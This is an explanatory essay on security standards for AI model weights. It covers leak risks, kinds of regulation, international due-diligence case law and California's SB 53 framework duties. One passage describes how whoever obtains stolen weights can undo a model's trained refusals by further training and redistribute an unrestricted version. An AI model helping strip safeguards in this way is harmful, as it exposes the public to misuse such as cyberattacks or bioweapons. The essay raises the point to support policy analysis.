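# Self-authored and prescribed security standards for AI model weights as a measure of due diligence

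## Model weights, security standards and due diligence: the basic terms

Training an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who copies this file can run the model without the company that trained it. Governments have begun to treat the security of model weights as a public matter because the most capable models may help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. International law may also oblige a state to exercise due diligence over the companies in its territory, which means making the effort reasonably expected of it to prevent serious harm. Judging that effort requires a benchmark for how much security is enough. The main laws now in force largely leave the benchmark open and instead require each frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) to write and follow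 its own security standard. Whether such standards can add up to a benchmark for states is disputed, and the debate uses terms from computer security, regulation and international law.

### Model weights

Current AI models consist of a fixed structure of arithmetic operations and the numbers used in them, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using very large amounts of text and other data until the model gives useful outputs. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes weights as billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge.

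*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, explains why the weights deserve protection ahead of the training data or the code. They are the product of everything that was expensive about the model: the computing power, the data and the algorithmic improvements. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is the structure into which the weights fit, and the thief may be able to infer it from them. RAND estimated the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

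Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast weights with research ideas, which leak through conversations, documents and people's memories. Weights are a discrete file that a company can keep on secured servers. A frontier model's file runs to terabytes, so an unauthorised copy produces traffic that a monitor may notice. But customers expect a commercial model to be online at all hours, which makes it hard to take the simplest precaution of disconnecting the servers from the network.

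### Why a leak is permanent

A developer whose model weights are copied still has the original, so it may not notice that anyone else has them, and it has no access to the copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that when a developer deliberately publishes weights, hosting sites can take the file down, but anyone who stored or reposted it keeps it. The same is true of stolen weights.

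A developer that hosts its own model can filter what users ask, watch for misuse and close accounts. These protections do not apply when someone else runs a copy of the weights. The model may also have learned in training to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on harmful examples can undo that. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that whoever obtains the weights could strip out the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale.

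Few such losses are publicly documented, and the sources describe them differently. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if "leak" means any loss of control over the file and "theft" means only that an outsider deliberately took it. A duty to keep dangerous models from spreading would have to cover both. The short list of known thefts is also weak evidence that thefts are rare, since a company may not know that someone has copied its file.

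A leak, though permanent, does less additional harm if the leaked capability soon becomes common anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best freely downloadable ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a rate that cuts the requirement to an eighth in two years. On these figures, weight security can delay others' access to a capability but cannot prevent it permanently. The delay may still be very valuable, because defenders can use it to repair software or prepare medical countermeasures, and because a thief takes the most capable model when nobody has prepared for it.

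### Why one weak developer matters

Several companies in several countries hold models of roughly similar ability, and an attacker who wants such a model needs only one of them. A small calculation shows what follows. Suppose that developer *i* loses its weights in a given year with probability *p*ᵢ, independently of the others. The probability that at least one set of weights escapes is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

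In a hypothetical group of five developers that each run a risk of 1 per cent, P is about 5 per cent. If one of them is careless and runs a risk of 20 per cent, P rises to about 23 per cent. If the four careful firms then halve their own risk, P falls only to about 22 per cent. Reducing the careless firm's risk to 1 per cent instead would return P to about 5 per cent.

The calculation assumes that all five models are equally dangerous, but a firm whose model trails the others by a year or more matters less than the formula implies. It also assumes that the firms' risks are independent, which is doubtful. Developers may share suppliers and software, so one flaw could expose several of them, and a determined attacker who fails at one firm will move on to an easier one.

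Security differs from firm to firm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. Reuters' Alexandra Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (2026) that the US congressman Ro Khanna had written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about attempts to gain access to their weights and about their defences. He wrote that a country's security and economic prospects had never before depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. A state that supervises its own developers strictly is still exposed to a leak from a developer in another state, which gives it a reason to want a benchmark that is binding in both states.

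### Three kinds of rule

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the standard treatment, distinguishes technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation. The same division applies to security standards for model weights with little adjustment.

A *prescribed control* is a specific measure that a developer must take, such as encrypting stored weights. An inspector can check for compliance, but a compliant developer can still be insecure. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but a server generally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an attacker who gets into the running server may read them there. Lists of controls also become outdated, and legislatures are slow to amend them.

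A *required result*, such as "withstand criminal groups", names an outcome and leaves the means to the developer. This is closer to what the public wants, and the developer can replace an outdated measure without permission. But the result is hard to observe. A year without a known theft may mean that the defences were strong, that nobody attempted a theft, or that nobody noticed one. Hired testers who imitate an attack give some evidence, but only about attackers no more skilled than they are. The phrase "criminal groups" also needs a definition, since such groups differ widely in money and skill. RAND's five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last, are one attempt to supply such definitions.

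Under a *duty to plan*, the state orders the developer to write down how it will secure its weights and then to do what it wrote, without prescribing a particular measure or outcome. Coglianese and Lazer call this approach management-based regulation and drew their cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. In an earlier working paper, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) wrote that it shifts policy discretion from the government regulator to the regulated firm. In the AI industry, the resulting document is usually part of a frontier AI framework, in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks.

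A duty to plan produces a self-authored standard, because the developer writes the content even where a statute compels it to write something. The content of a prescribed standard comes from someone else, such as a legislature, a regulator or a standards body, and may consist of controls, results or a mixture. Authorship does not determine form, however. A developer that promises in its own framework to keep out cybercrime syndicates has set itself a required result. A legislature can also prescribe a result in such general words that the developer must supply most of the content, and the vaguer the result, the closer the rule is to a duty to plan. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a required result by obliging providers of the most advanced models to ensure the models' cyber and physical security. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, found the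 Act relatively vague about how providers should carry out their duties. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of regulatory approaches to frontier AI, treats specificity as a choice that policymakers face separately for legislation, regulation and voluntary standards.

### Due diligence and the chain down to the security team

In international law, due diligence is a duty of conduct, meaning that the state must make a reasonable effort but does not guarantee success. If thieves take weights from a company that the state supervised properly, the theft alone does not show a breach. Under a duty of result, any leak would be a breach, however good the security had been. Due diligence therefore requires an assessment of the security, and tribunals in other fields have made comparable assessments case by case.

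Whether states already owe such a duty over AI developers is open to argument. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that they do. They start from the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and, reading it together with the human right to life, conclude that states have a positive obligation to regulate private AI development. The claim that it is a general principle is the most open to challenge, since they acknowledge that its exact legal contours remain debated. Their subject is human extinction, and theft of weights is a more ordinary danger, but leaks are also irreversible. A more traditional argument would rest on a state's duty not to let its territory become a source of serious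 harm to other states. The chain of causes would then be longer than in the usual case of a polluting factory, because a thief and perhaps a later buyer stand between the company and the victim.

On either view the duty falls on the state, but a company controls the locks, passwords and staff checks. International law requires reasonable effort from the state, which passes a statute or empowers a regulator. The statute binds the developer, which adopts a written standard, and the developer's security team uses that standard to decide who may read which file on which server. At each step, someone has to define "adequate" in more detail than the previous step did.

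The links can fail separately. If a company breaks a sound standard although the state inspected it regularly, the state has a good defence. But a company may also follow its standard fully and lose its weights because the standard was weak. If the state had let the company decide what the standard required, the state can cite a statute that refers to the company's document, and the inquiry into the state's effort ends with a text written by the company it was supervising.

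### Three tests for a benchmark

For a security standard to serve as a measure of due diligence, its content must be statable, meaning that a reader can write down what it requires without asking the developer what it meant. "Encrypt stored weights" easily meets this test, but "appropriate security" does not until somebody specifies what is appropriate. Duties to plan are particularly difficult to state because, as Coglianese and Lazer note, regulators who impose them face real ambiguity about what counts as "good management".

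It must also allow comparison between developers, since a firm can be recognised as careless only by comparison with others. This is difficult because published frameworks use different scales. Among the frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares, OpenAI's has two levels, High and Critical, Anthropic's has numbered AI Safety Levels, NVIDIA's scores models from MR1 to MR5, and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, uses Levels 1 to 4. An outsider cannot tell from the numbering whether one firm's third level requires stronger security than another's.

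The last requirement is that an outsider can check compliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessment of the frameworks has been limited so far, because most are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. Full publication would be a poor remedy because a detailed account of the defences would help attackers, and RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly share some security information. An inspector or auditor with confidential access would meet the requirement, provided that a state could later show what the inspector had found.

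A standard could pass all three tests and still be too weak. "Lock the server room" is clear, permits comparison and is easy to inspect, but it would stop very few of the people who want to steal a frontier model. The tests establish that a tribunal could apply a standard, but not how strict the standard should be.

### The case for self-authored standards and the case against

One argument for self-authored standards is that the developer knows how its systems fit together, which staff need access and which defences would stop the research. RAND agrees that organisations are right to develop their own threat models and security strategies, though it does not advocate relying on these alone. Attack methods change from month to month, and a company can revise its own standard faster than a parliament can amend a law. A written plan also constrains the developer. CSET makes this point about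 risk in general under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Providers choose how much risk they will accept, but they have to choose in advance, which keeps them from adjusting their tolerance when a release is imminent.

Developers know their own systems, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold. They may therefore know less than governments about the most capable attackers, especially foreign intelligence services.

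The main argument against self-authored standards concerns incentives. *From Principles to Rules* gives three reasons why policymakers should not rely on self-regulation: developers' interests diverge from the public's, the costs of an accident fall on outsiders and may exceed what the developer could pay, and democratic governments ought to have a say over a technology with such wide effects. A theft of model weights hurts the developer too, but the developer bears only part of the total harm. Suppose a theft would cost the company D and everyone else S. A company that considers only its own losses will spend on security as long as an extra dollar reduces its expected loss, the probability of theft times D, by more than a dollar. The public would want it to apply the same test to D + S. If S is many times D, the company will stop spending much too early, even if it acts in good faith. RAND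 adds a concern that does not depend on incentives, that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own organisation.

These objections have most force against purely voluntary self-regulation. A statute that requires a developer to publish a plan and punishes departures from it deals with broken promises. It does much less about promises that were too modest to begin with, and it may even reward them, because a modest promise is easier to keep. Much therefore depends on whether the regulator can judge if the plan is strong enough, and not only if the developer followed it. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe management-based regulation as government directing organisations to regulate themselves while reserving the power to oversee whether the result is adequate. A regulator with that power can send a weak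 plan back while still drawing on what the developer knows.

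## How international tribunals decide what due diligence requires

No international tribunal appears to have ruled on a theft of model weights. The nearest decisions concern warships, sea mines, factory pollution, deep-sea mining and greenhouse gases. In each, judges had to decide, usually without a written rule, how much effort a state owed to others when the danger came from its territory or from companies under its supervision. Later courts cite both judgments and advisory opinions, in which a court answers a legal question from an international body, although a judgment binds only the states in the dispute and an advisory opinion binds nobody. The reasoning has built up over about 150 years.

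### The Alabama Claims, 1872

During the American Civil War, Confederate agents ordered warships from private British yards, although Britain had declared itself neutral. One of them, the *Alabama*, was still under construction near Liverpool when the United States minister in London sent the British government evidence of its purpose. The government hesitated, and the ship sailed in July 1862. It took on guns off the Azores and captured or destroyed more than sixty merchant vessels. After the war the United States claimed compensation, and five arbitrators met in Geneva to decide the claim.

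Britain and the United States had agreed on the test beforehand, in the Treaty of Washington (1871). A neutral government had to use due diligence to stop anyone from fitting out a vessel on its territory if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the vessel would make war on a country with which it was at peace. Britain denied that this had been the law in 1862 but let the arbitrators apply it. The treaty did not define due diligence, so the arbitrators decided that a neutral must exercise it in exact proportion to the risks that a failure would create for either side in the war.

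Britain argued, among other defences, that its Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 gave officials too little power to seize a ship on suspicion. The arbitrators held that a government cannot justify a failure in due diligence by pleading that its legal means of action were insufficient. They also held that a British colonial court's release of a second cruiser, the *Florida*, at Nassau did not relieve Britain of its responsibility under international law. The order to detain the *Alabama* had come too late for anyone to carry out. The arbitrators awarded $15.5 million in gold.

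This case is the closest to a loss of weights, because a private company made something dangerous, it left the country, and others used it against a third party. The shipyard sold willingly, whereas a developer whose weights are stolen is itself a victim, but the ruling on domestic law does not depend on that difference. Suppose a state's statute lets the regulator enforce only what a developer has written in its own framework. If the framework was weak and the weights were stolen, the state could not defend itself by saying that the regulator had no power to demand more. A domestic finding that the developer had followed its framework would not settle whether the state had exercised due diligence.

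### Fumes and mines, 1941 and 1949

The next step was a 1941 arbitral award over a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted across the border and damaged land in the American state of Washington. The arbitrators held that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is of serious consequence and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, traced the duty to prevent cross-border environmental harm to this award.

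The *Corfu Channel* case (1949) extended the idea beyond pollution. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The ICJ refused to infer that Albania knew about them merely because it controlled the territory, but it accepted indirect evidence because the state that controls a place also controls most of the proof. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and naval experts sent by the Court reported that lookouts on the coast would have noticed the minelaying. The Court concluded that Albania must have known. It held that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to infringe another state's rights (p. 22).

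The Court therefore judged Albania by what it knew and what it could still do once it knew. Albania had warned neither shipping in general nor the approaching destroyers, and the Court held it responsible for that failure. The same reasoning would apply to officials who learn that someone has copied a set of weights. They cannot recall the file, but promptly warning other governments takes little effort and gives those governments time to prepare.

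### The 2001 articles and the *Genocide* case

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists that drafts statements of the law, adopted articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles are not a treaty, but courts cite them. Article 3 requires the state where the activity takes place to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm or at least minimise the risk. Article 2 counts either a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm as a risk. The second kind of risk fits the theft of model weights well, because nobody can say that a theft would probably end in catastrophe.

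Article 10 lists what states should weigh when they negotiate a fair balance between one state's risky activity and its neighbours' interests. The factors include the cost of prevention, the standards the affected state applies to similar activities, and the standards used in comparable regional or international practice. The article is therefore an early basis for comparing one state's rules with another's.

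Article 1 limits the articles to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, and the Commission was thinking of activities such as running factories and dams. A pathogen designed with a stolen model would do physical harm, but only after several people had made their own decisions, so the state where the developer was based would argue that the articles do not cover it. A claimant might do better to start from the *Corfu Channel* rule, which has no such restriction, and use the articles by analogy.

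In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the *Genocide* case, the ICJ held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, although Serbia had not itself committed it. The Court held that states must use all means reasonably available to them, and that whether a state has done so must be assessed *in concreto*, that is, on the facts of the particular case (para. 430). Those facts include the state's capacity to influence the people who did the harm. The Court added that a state cannot excuse itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed anyway. This matters for model weights because a host state might argue that no defence would have stopped a foreign intelligence service.

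### *Pulp Mills*: each state's own law supplies the content

Argentina and Uruguay share the River Uruguay under a 1975 treaty. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on its bank without first informing the joint river commission, and Argentina sued. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the ICJ found that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and consult, but did not find that it had breached its duty to prevent pollution.

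Later courts keep returning to several passages in the judgment. Paragraph 101 obliges a state to use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. Paragraph 197 requires the state not only to adopt suitable rules but also to enforce them vigilantly and exercise administrative control over operators. Under paragraph 204, a state has not been diligent if it allows a project that may cause serious cross-border harm without first studying the likely damage in an environmental impact assessment.

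In paragraph 205, the Court found that general international law does not "specify the scope and content of an environmental impact assessment". Each state decides the content in its legislation or when it authorises the project, but it must take into account the project's nature and size, its likely harm, and the need for diligence in carrying out the assessment.

A government that lets developers write their own security standards would rely on *Pulp Mills*, but the judgment gives it less support than first appears. The Court let each state decide what an environmental impact assessment must contain, either in legislation or when authorising a project. It did not say that each state may also decide how much protection its neighbours receive. Nor did it consider whether a state may pass the choice to a company, as a law does when it lets the company write its own standard and requires no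 official to approve it.

In 2015 the ICJ limited how far a state can rely on its own law, in a dispute over a road that Costa Rica had built along the San Juan River on its border with Nicaragua. Costa Rica argued that its law excused it from an environmental impact assessment in an emergency. The Court replied that paragraph 205 of its *Pulp Mills* judgment concerns the content of an assessment, and that a domestic exemption cannot remove the international duty to carry one out. The arbitrators in the *Alabama* case had reasoned similarly.

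The Court was also stricter about the mill's technology than about the study. It compared the mill with a 2001 European Commission reference document on the best available techniques for making pulp, which the parties had treated as the industry standard. Although neither Argentina nor Uruguay belongs to the European Union, the Court could use the document because it was specific and neither side contested it. A tribunal could use a technical standard for weight security in the same way, even a non-binding one, if both states accepted it as a fair description of good practice.

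### The seabed opinion: uniform standards and states "of convenience"

A company that wants to mine the deep seabed beyond national waters, which the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls "the Area", needs a state to sponsor it. Nauru, a very small Pacific state that was sponsoring a company, feared liability beyond its means. It prompted the International Seabed Authority, the treaty body that regulates this mining, to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what sponsoring states must do and when they are liable. The Chamber answered in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

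The Chamber concluded in paragraph 158 that the general rules on responsibility apply equally to rich and poor sponsoring states. It reasoned in paragraph 159 that if poorer states faced lighter duties, companies from developed states could set up subsidiaries there, acquire the local nationality and obtain sponsorship in the hope of less burdensome controls. The spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would jeopardise the "uniform application of the highest standards of protection". The term "of convenience" recalls flags of convenience, where shipowners register vessels in countries with light regulation.

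AI developers could do the same more cheaply. A mining company needs a ship and a concession, but a developer can incorporate a subsidiary in a lenient state and copy the weights to a data centre there. The company, its engineers and its servers might then be in different countries, and it would be unclear which state owes the duty, a question that did not arise in the seabed cases. Under *Corfu Channel*, the state where the servers are located is an obvious candidate, since a theft would happen there. If that state may set a lower standard because it has less expertise, developers have a reason to choose it.

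The regulations required states to apply the precautionary approach according to their capabilities, so the ITLOS Chamber accepted in paragraph 161 that this requirement may be stricter for developed states. It made no such allowance for the duty to follow "best environmental practices". Under paragraph 162, the relevant measure is the level of scientific knowledge and technical capability available to the particular state in the relevant field, rather than whether the state is labelled developed or developing.

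In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ left the content of an assessment to national law, while the Chamber insisted on uniformity in the seabed opinion. The Chamber explained the difference in paragraph 149. It cited the ICJ's remark that general international law does not specify the content of an assessment, then pointed out that the Authority's regulations and recommendations add precision for seabed mining. In 2002, for example, the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission had listed the exploration activities that need a prior assessment. The Chamber therefore had detailed rules from an outside body, whereas the ICJ had found none that bound the two parties on the content of the study. Weight security today is closer to the situation in *Pulp Mills*.

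The seabed regime also exempts a sponsoring state from liability for its contractor's failures if the state has adopted laws and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate for securing compliance". This defence protects careful states, and it works because the contractor must comply with obligations it did not write. If a state could use the same defence for a law that only holds an AI developer to its own security framework, the state would escape liability however little the framework required.

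### The climate opinions: stringent, objective and open to review

Two later opinions concern greenhouse gases. ITLOS issued the first, *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2024), at the request of a group of small island states. The ICJ issued the second in July 2025, at the request of the United Nations General Assembly. The ICJ adopted much of the Tribunal's reasoning, and the two opinions agree closely on due diligence.

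Both courts described the standard for climate harm as stringent. The ICJ reasoned in paragraphs 137 and 138 of its 2025 opinion that due diligence ordinarily depends on the facts of each case, but that judges may identify a general standard of conduct where the overall character of the risk calls for one. The Court thought that climate change called for one because the risk is universal, urgent and scientifically beyond dispute. The underlying principle, set out in paragraph 275, is that the standard becomes more demanding as the harm becomes more probable and more serious.

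Both courts also limited what a state may decide for itself. ITLOS told the island states that the necessary measures "should be determined objectively", taking account of the best available science and relevant international rules. Fietta's *ITLOS delivers unanimous advisory opinion on obligations of UNCLOS Parties*, a law firm's summary, highlights the same wording. In paragraph 300 of its opinion, the ICJ said that whether and how each element of due diligence applies is to be determined objectively. A government's sincere belief that it had done enough would therefore not be a defence.

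The ICJ held in paragraph 287 of its opinion that states must take current standards into account, and that these may come from binding and non-binding sources, including recommended technical norms and practices. It went further than the Seabed Chamber on capacity. In paragraphs 290 to 292, it treated each state's capabilities as a key factor and quoted the International Law Commission's commentary that a state with a well-developed economy and highly evolved systems of governance owes a higher degree of care. Diligence requires more of a state as its capacity grows. The Court also said that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption.

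The closest precedent for a self-authored standard is the Court's treatment of national climate plans. Under the Paris Agreement (2015), each country writes its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution. In paragraphs 237 to 249, the Court rejected some governments' argument that the content of these plans was "self-defined" or a matter of discretion. The article that requires a plan does not specify its content, which the Court took to imply neither specific requirements nor unlimited freedom. But under the next paragraph of the treaty, each plan "will" go beyond the last one and reflect the party's highest possible ambition, and the Court read "will" as prescriptive. Other provisions require the plans to be transparent and comparable, which would be pointless if a party could write whatever it liked. The Court therefore concluded that the plans must together be capable of limiting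 warming to 1.5°C and that each party must do its utmost.

A tribunal could use this method to review a document written by the party it binds. Applying the method to AI developers would be difficult for two reasons. The Court had a treaty with a numerical goal, a duty to improve and rules on reporting, and no treaty provides any of these for AI model weights. Security frameworks are also written by companies, whereas the plans were written by states.

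Emissions are also cumulative, so one country's extra cuts can make up for another's shortfall, and it makes sense to ask whether all the plans together are sufficient. But a leak of model weights at one careless developer undoes the work of the others. A tribunal would therefore have to ask whether each developer's standard reaches a minimum, and someone would first have to state that minimum.

Neither ITLOS nor the ICJ applied the stringent standard to a particular state's record. *"Stringent Due Diligence", Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States*, a commentary on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, notes that ITLOS addressed states' obligations but not the consequences of breaching them. The ICJ did consider legal consequences, but for states in general.

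### Applying the sources to a stolen set of weights

Across these decisions, judges draw the content of due diligence from five sources.

| Source | What the judges examine | Where they rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | How probable and how serious the harm is | *Alabama* award; 2025 climate opinion, para. 275 |
| Knowledge | What the state knew or should have found out | *Corfu Channel*, pp. 18–22; 2025 climate opinion, para. 283 |
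| Capacity | The state's expertise, resources and influence | *Genocide* case, para. 430; seabed opinion, para. 162; 2025 climate opinion, paras. 290–292 |
| Science | The best available evidence on dangers and remedies | 2025 climate opinion, paras. 278–286 |
| Agreed technical rules | Treaty rules, recommended norms, accepted industry references | *Pulp Mills*, on best available techniques; seabed opinion, para. 149; 2025 climate opinion, para. 287 |

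Suppose criminals copy the weights of a frontier model from a developer's servers in one country, the host state, and sell them. A buyer removes the safeguards and uses the model to disable hospitals in a second country, which brings a claim against the host state.

The claimant could partly establish risk. The severity of the possible harm would count heavily, and the host state's own laws might help to prove it, since a state that regulates a model because it could cause mass casualties would struggle to deny the danger later. Probability would be harder to prove. The ICJ applies its most demanding standard where generally recognised evidence makes serious harm highly probable, and no such evidence exists for the theft of weights. Druzin and colleagues similarly concede that there is no scientific consensus on the exact probability of human extinction. The claimant would therefore rely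 on precaution. In its seabed opinion, ITLOS held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", and the ICJ agreed in 2025. Press reports of leaked models and warnings from security researchers would probably qualify.

Whether a state knew of the danger would depend on what its officials had read and asked for. Under *Corfu Channel*, a state is not assumed to know everything that happens on its territory, and a theft of data is much harder to see from outside than minelaying. But the ICJ also said in paragraph 283 that states must actively seek the information they need to assess a danger, so a government that never asked its developers how they protect weights could not rely on its ignorance. A government that asked and received a weak framework would be in a worse position after a leak than it might expect, because the document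 would prove that it knew the protections were weak. This could give a cautious government a reason not to read the frameworks closely, and the duty to seek information only partly removes that incentive.

Capacity is the source most clearly present. The states that host the leading developers are mostly rich and technically advanced, and the capacity that matters is expertise in the relevant field. A tribunal could also fault a state for withholding classified intelligence about attackers from the developers. The difficult case would be a small state that hosts a large data centre for the investment. It could ask for leniency under paragraphs 290 to 292 of the climate opinion, and the claimant would cite the Chamber's warning about states of convenience in reply. The claimant's argument seems stronger where the state chose to attract the business.

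A tribunal would have only partial scientific evidence on the security of model weights. For climate change, the ICJ could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which it called comprehensive and authoritative restatements of the best available science. The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest counterpart, but it surveys a young field and reports that the evidence on developers' safeguards is thin. More can be said about the available precautions than about the probability of harm. In paragraph 286, the Court expects states to use readily available technologies against a risk, and it recognizes that cost may be crucial to what can be expected of a state. Encrypting stored weights and strictly limiting who may read them are inexpensive, ordinary precautions, so a tribunal could expect a host state to require them. It could not expect a state to require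 hardware or procedures that are still experimental.

States have agreed almost no technical rules for protecting AI model weights. No treaty sets the level of protection a company must provide, whereas treaties do set protection requirements for nuclear material. States have given the International Seabed Authority a mandate to write rules for seabed mining, but no body has such a mandate for weights. RAND's five security levels are detailed enough to be useful, but one research organisation wrote them, and a host state could deny that they bind it or even that they describe normal practice. A tribunal might still use them if both parties accepted them, as happened with the pulp industry's reference document, but a state whose case they would weaken has little reason to accept them.

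The claimant would also have to connect the leak to the attack. Fietta reports that ITLOS acknowledged that causation is inherently hard to establish when many sources pollute the sea. A stolen model presents a different problem, because the claimant must prove that the attackers used that model and not a freely downloadable one. If there is no evidence of which model they used, the claim may fail however careless the host state was.

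### Whether a flexible standard is a standard

A critic can object that a duty that varies with risk, knowledge, capacity and the state of science prescribes nothing, because no government could work out in advance what it must do, and any government could argue after a leak that its efforts had been reasonable in the circumstances. The ICJ conceded in paragraph 300 of the climate opinion that applying the standard may be complex because it varies and evolves.

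The usual reply is that courts apply such standards all the time, as when judges in domestic negligence cases ask what a reasonable person would have done. The international record supports this up to a point. The Geneva arbitrators held Britain liable for the Confederate cruisers *Alabama* and *Florida*, and for the *Shenandoah* only from the time it took on crew in Melbourne. They rejected the claims over several other ships. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its duty to consult Argentina but not its duty to prevent pollution. A standard has some content if tribunals can use it to separate breaches from non-breaches and give reasons that others can criticise.

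But in those cases Britain acted too late, Albania gave no warning, and Serbia made no serious attempt to use its influence. Judges can recognise such near-total failures without knowing precisely what full diligence would have required. In *Pulp Mills* they had to judge something subtler, the quality of an industrial plant, but they had a technical document to compare it with. No tribunal has decided whether a state's moderate effort was enough when no accepted technical reference existed.

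A leak of weights could easily be that case. If the host state had no law or ignored specific warnings, the existing decisions are probably enough to establish a breach. They give little guidance where the state had a statute, the developer followed its own framework, and the parties disagree about whether the defences should have been one level stronger. A tribunal could then defer to the host state under paragraph 205, appoint experts as the ICJ did in *Corfu Channel*, or adopt an outside standard. The case law does not require it to choose any particular one of these.

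The comparison with negligence also fails because international rulings on due diligence are rare and come late. Domestic courts hear thousands of negligence claims, and each ruling makes the next one more predictable. An international tribunal generally needs both states' consent before it can hear a dispute, and few disputes over due diligence reach judgment. A ruling on a stolen model would arrive years after the theft, when nobody could recover the weights. A developer's security team would have to choose this year between planning for criminals and planning for an intelligence service without the help of such a ruling.

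## California, New York and Illinois: laws that bind a developer to its own framework

Three US states have passed laws requiring AI developers to write a frontier AI framework and follow it. California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed on 19 December, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The legislature later rewrote the act. Illinois joined them in July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires an audit.

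### California's ten topics

The core of SB 53 is California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in force since January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics. Most concern the dangers of the model itself, such as how the developer decides that a capability could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it then applies and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

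The opening verbs create duties that the state can enforce. A company breaks the law if it publishes no framework, publishes one that does not cover weights, or does not follow the one it published. If its framework requires two employees to approve every export of weights, an engineer's unapproved export is a violation even if no outsider obtains the weights.

The word "approaches" requires only a description. The section does not specify which attackers the practices must stop or which controls they must include, and it does not require the practices to be adequate or reasonable. Suppose thieves copy weights from two companies that had not encrypted their stored files. Company A had promised encryption in its framework, so the state can sue it. Company B had written that it takes security measures in proportion to its own assessment of the risk. To win against B, the state would have to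 show that B never made the assessment or ignored it. Although their defences were the same, the company that made the clearer promise faces more legal risk, which gives every developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

A prosecutor could argue that SB 53 sets a minimum standard. The first topic a framework must address is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", and a company that incorporates none of them has arguably not addressed it. The company would answer that its approach is to consider each standard on its merits. The prosecutor could also cite the legislature's statement, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That phrase is close to due diligence, but it is in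 a statement of intent, outside the section that creates the duties. The International Court of Justice relied on an operative treaty clause about each party's highest possible ambition when it limited what states could put in their self-written climate plans. SB 53 has no such clause, so a court would probably find no minimum.

A Californian developer may also weaken its framework over time. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification, but nobody has to approve the justification. The Paris Agreement, by contrast, requires each national plan to go beyond the last.

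### Which weights and which companies

The word "unreleased" in the clause on weights could refer to models the company has not yet launched, in which case the clause would stop covering a model once customers can use it. It could also refer to weights the company has not published, which would include those of a commercial chatbot whose weights remain on the company's servers. The second reading fits the grammar better, since "unreleased" describes the weights, and makes more sense, since a launched model is no less dangerous to lose. But the developer drafts the framework and can adopt the first, narrower reading until somebody challenges it.

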